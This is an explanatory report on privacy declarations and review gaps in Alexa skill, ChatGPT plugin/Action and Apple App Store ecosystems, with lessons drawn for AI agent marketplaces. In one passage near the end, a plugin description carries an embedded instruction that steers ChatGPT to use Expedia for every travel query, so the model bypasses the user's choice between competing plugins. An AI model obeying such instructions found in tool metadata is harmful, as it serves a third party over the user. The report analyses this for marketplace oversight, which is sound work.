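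Sometimes the person responsible for an app doesn't fill in its privacy label themselves. Appy Pie builds apps for businesses that don't want to write code. Xiao and colleagues found 15 of its apps whose labels declared no data collection, although their privacy policies or descriptions disclosed some. Agent marketplaces that let software draft declarations could have the same kind of error.

Misunderstanding also contributed to inaccurate labels. *Disclosure Divergence* describes a study in which researchers watched developers complete Apple's labels and found that they often misread the terms or weren't sure what to disclose. These findings are consistent with those for agent skills, where Wu, Li and Liu also attributed most mismatches to oversight, though their classifications were unchecked.

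### What stores checked and what they didn't

Amazon's Alexa voice assistant offers "skills" from outside publishers. An Alexa skill resembles a connector more than an agent skill, because its code can run on the publisher's server and Amazon doesn't review changes to it. In January 2020, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 different skills from the stores of seven countries for their paper *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021).

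Amazon required a privacy policy only from Alexa skills that requested certain personal data through its permission system. In the US store, 28.5% of all skills linked to a policy. Of the 1,423 skills required to have one, 90% linked to a real policy. The requirement may not explain the whole gap, since publishers who collect data have other reasons to write a policy. But only 13.6% of skills for children, which Amazon did not require to have a policy, had one.

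Amazon checked that the link to an Alexa skill's privacy policy worked, but didn't check that the policy covered the data the skill requested. Lentzsch and colleagues compared the permission requests of 1,124 skills with their policies and found that 262 (23.3%) didn't fully disclose what they requested. These included 100 skills whose policy links were dead by the time the researchers followed them. Without those skills, about 16% of the policies were incomplete. Two popular policy templates accounted for the errors in 46 skills. One of them referred only to "information", without saying what kind.

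Other parts of the review were inconsistent. Amazon approved skills that the researchers submitted under the names of Microsoft and Samsung, but flagged one submitted under the name of Philips. An approved travel skill later began asking users for their phone numbers, and Amazon did not review it again. Even so, the researchers found no substantial abuse of confusingly similar skill names, so a gap in a store's checks doesn't prove that attackers are using it.

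OpenAI's first stores had similar weaknesses. ChatGPT plugins, launched in March 2023, connected the chatbot to outside services. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 plugins and identified 35 that could harvest users' data and 27 that could expose users' accounts. The paper said these risks might result from bugs or poor design. One plugin, which turned conversations into PDF files, had a policy stating that it collected no personal information, but in the researchers' test it received a conversation containing login details. OpenAI told the researchers that the issues they reported didn't pose a security risk to the platform.

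Plugins later became Actions, which developers build into custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. OpenAI required every Action to have a privacy policy. Wu, Jaff and colleagues found 4,592 Actions and could download a policy for 94% of them (*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, 2024), but many of the policies were useless. Of those that appeared at least four times, 27% were empty and 5% were OpenAI's own.

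Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy consistent with all the data they collected, although nearly half had policies that covered more than half of it. A language model made these comparisons. Two people checked its work and found that it caught almost every real inconsistency, but about 13% of those it reported were false, so the true share of fully consistent policies is probably somewhat higher. Some Actions also collected passwords and access tokens, which OpenAI prohibited.

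Amazon and OpenAI both received the documents they asked for, but the contents were unreliable. An operator that checks only whether an agent publisher has completed a form should expect unreliable information too.

### What Apple's rejection figures can show

Apple reviews apps more closely than OpenAI reviewed GPTs, and it rejects apps with hidden or undocumented features. This rule is a broad version of the ban on undeclared capabilities. Apple rejected more than 22,000 submissions under it in 2025, according to the company's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). It also rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and over 371,000 for copying other apps, spamming or misleading users.

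These figures show that Apple enforces its rules. They can't show whether the rules deter anyone, because the number of rejections depends on three things:

rejections = submissions × share with a hidden feature × share of those that Apple catches

Apple reviewed about 9.1 million submissions and rejected 22,000 for hidden features. That count doesn't show how common hidden features are, because the share Apple catches is unknown. If it catches 90%, about 0.27% of submissions contained one. If it catches 10%, about 2.4% did, and nearly 200,000 got through. A fall in rejections next year could mean that developers were hiding fewer features or that Apple was catching fewer. The figures also leave out developers deterred by the rule. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that deceptive apps sometimes get past Apple's review, but nobody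 has published a rate.

Apple's rejection totals are no easier to interpret. Apple rejected 1.93 million of 7.77 million submissions in 2024, or 25%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). In 2025 it rejected 23%. The drop doesn't necessarily reflect better behaviour, because the developers and their apps may also have changed. Submissions grew by 17% in 2025, and Apple attributes a surge in submissions to AI development tools.

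Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* adds that developers may submit the same app several times, and that 387,087 submissions were approved after an earlier rejection. Some of those developers may have corrected a misleading description, while others may only have fixed a crash, but the report doesn't separate these cases.

Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and then changed to commit fraud. That is more than twice the number of submissions it rejected for hidden features, which supports checking builds again after approval. The penalties are severe. In 2025, Apple closed 193,035 developer accounts, nearly all for fraud, and restored 499 after 10,127 appeals. It also rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments that year. If Apple published how many of the rejected enrolments came from people it had already banned, outsiders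 could better judge whether the bans work.

### What changed after researchers reported Alexa skills

Better evidence would follow the same listings before and after someone intervened. The closest example comes from Alexa. *SkillVet* (Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, 2021) had found poor disclosure in about 43% of the skills that requested personal data. *Measuring Alexa Skill Privacy Practices across Three Years* (Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, 2022) then compared skills' permissions with their privacy policies in May 2019, July 2020 and April 2021. From August 2020, the researchers notified Amazon of 675 skills with poor disclosure, and also notified the developers when they had contact details.

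The table tracks skills that requested data but disclosed none of it in their policies. The first two columns cover every such skill in the English-language stores, and the third covers only those the researchers reported.

| What had happened by the next count | 302 skills, 2019 to 2020 | 659 skills, 2020 to 2021 | 246 reported skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still disclosed nothing | 66% | 48% | 43% |
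| Disclosed some of the data | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| Disclosed all of it | 2% | 25% | 17% |
| Stopped requesting the data | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Left the store | 30% | 13% | 18% |

In the first period, most bad declarations disappeared because the skills left the store. In the second, publishers corrected more of them than disappeared this way. A count of problem skills would not have shown this difference. Removing a skill protects its future users, but only a correction makes a listing more accurate. A publisher can also stop requesting the data, so that the skill matches what it already disclosed.

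The timing suggests that the reports helped, but the study had no comparison group. Of the reported skills, 17% were fully corrected, compared with 25% of all the skills that had disclosed nothing in July 2020. If the reports had caused most of the improvement, one would expect the reported skills to have the higher rate. Reported skills that already disclosed some of their data did better. Of these 429 skills, 211 went on to disclose all of it, though 99 ended up disclosing nothing.

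The published counts are not enough to calculate how the unreported skills fared. The researchers reported 429 partly disclosed skills in a process that began in August 2020, but their July snapshot contained only 176.

Disclosure also improved among new skills. Of those that arrived between 2019 and 2020 and requested personal data, 52% disclosed all of it, compared with 64% the following year. Most of these publishers can't have been responding to a report about their own skill, so a stricter review by Amazon is a more likely explanation. Edu and colleagues also think the review had improved.

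A comparison within the 2021 store suggests the same thing. Of the skills that requested data through Amazon's permission system, which came with the policy requirement, 64% disclosed all the data they requested, compared with 38% of 65 skills that asked users for personal information in conversation. The second group is small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Accurate declarations also went out of date. Of 447 skills with full disclosure in 2019, 80 disclosed nothing a year later because the links to their policies had stopped working. One prayer-times skill began requesting more data but kept its old policy. An operator could catch the dead links with an automatic weekly check.

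Agent marketplaces could produce stronger evidence than any of this with little effort. An operator with a thousand minor mismatches could warn a random half of the publishers, compare the two halves after a month, and then warn the rest. If it recorded corrections, dropped capabilities and withdrawals separately, it would learn whether warnings make declarations more accurate or only make the catalogue smaller. Mismatches that suggest theft are too urgent for such a trial.

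### What carries over to agents

Koc and colleagues group agent skills with Alexa skills, ChatGPT plugins and browser extensions, all of which outgrew their stores' checks. Honest errors should have almost the same causes in agent marketplaces as in earlier stores, since agent publishers also borrow code, copy templates and misread forms. About 2% of the GPTs that Wu, Jaff and colleagues studied contained a sample Action from OpenAI's creation page, which the developers had probably left in by accident.

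These mismatch rates are a poor guide to agents, however, because they depend on how each study chose its apps and what it counted as a declaration. A phone app's code also largely determines whether it sends the user's location, whereas much of what an agent's publisher receives depends on the conversation. The PDF plugin, for example, had no special function for collecting login details but received them because they were in the chat. A list of data types can't cover that case, so the publisher of such a plugin should declare that it receives whole conversations, including any secrets in them.

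Unlike a phone app's privacy label, an agent's declaration can also change what the agent does. Expedia's plugin description included an instruction for ChatGPT to use the plugin for every travel question. When Iqbal and colleagues installed it alongside two competing travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their travel requests to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. OpenAI's current rules forbid such descriptions. But Iqbal and colleagues argue that even a well-meant description can cause problems, because a model may interpret it too broadly or too narrowly.

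Testing will probably also find less in agents than in phone apps or Alexa skills. Xiao and colleagues' three-minute runs caught about 61% of the mismatches that people found in ordinary phone apps, where pressing the same button usually has the same effect. Edu and colleagues' software had to test Alexa skills by holding conversations with them. It tested about 35,000 skills and covered an estimated 81% of what they could do. Those skills mostly followed scripts, whereas an agent may respond to the same request differently each time.
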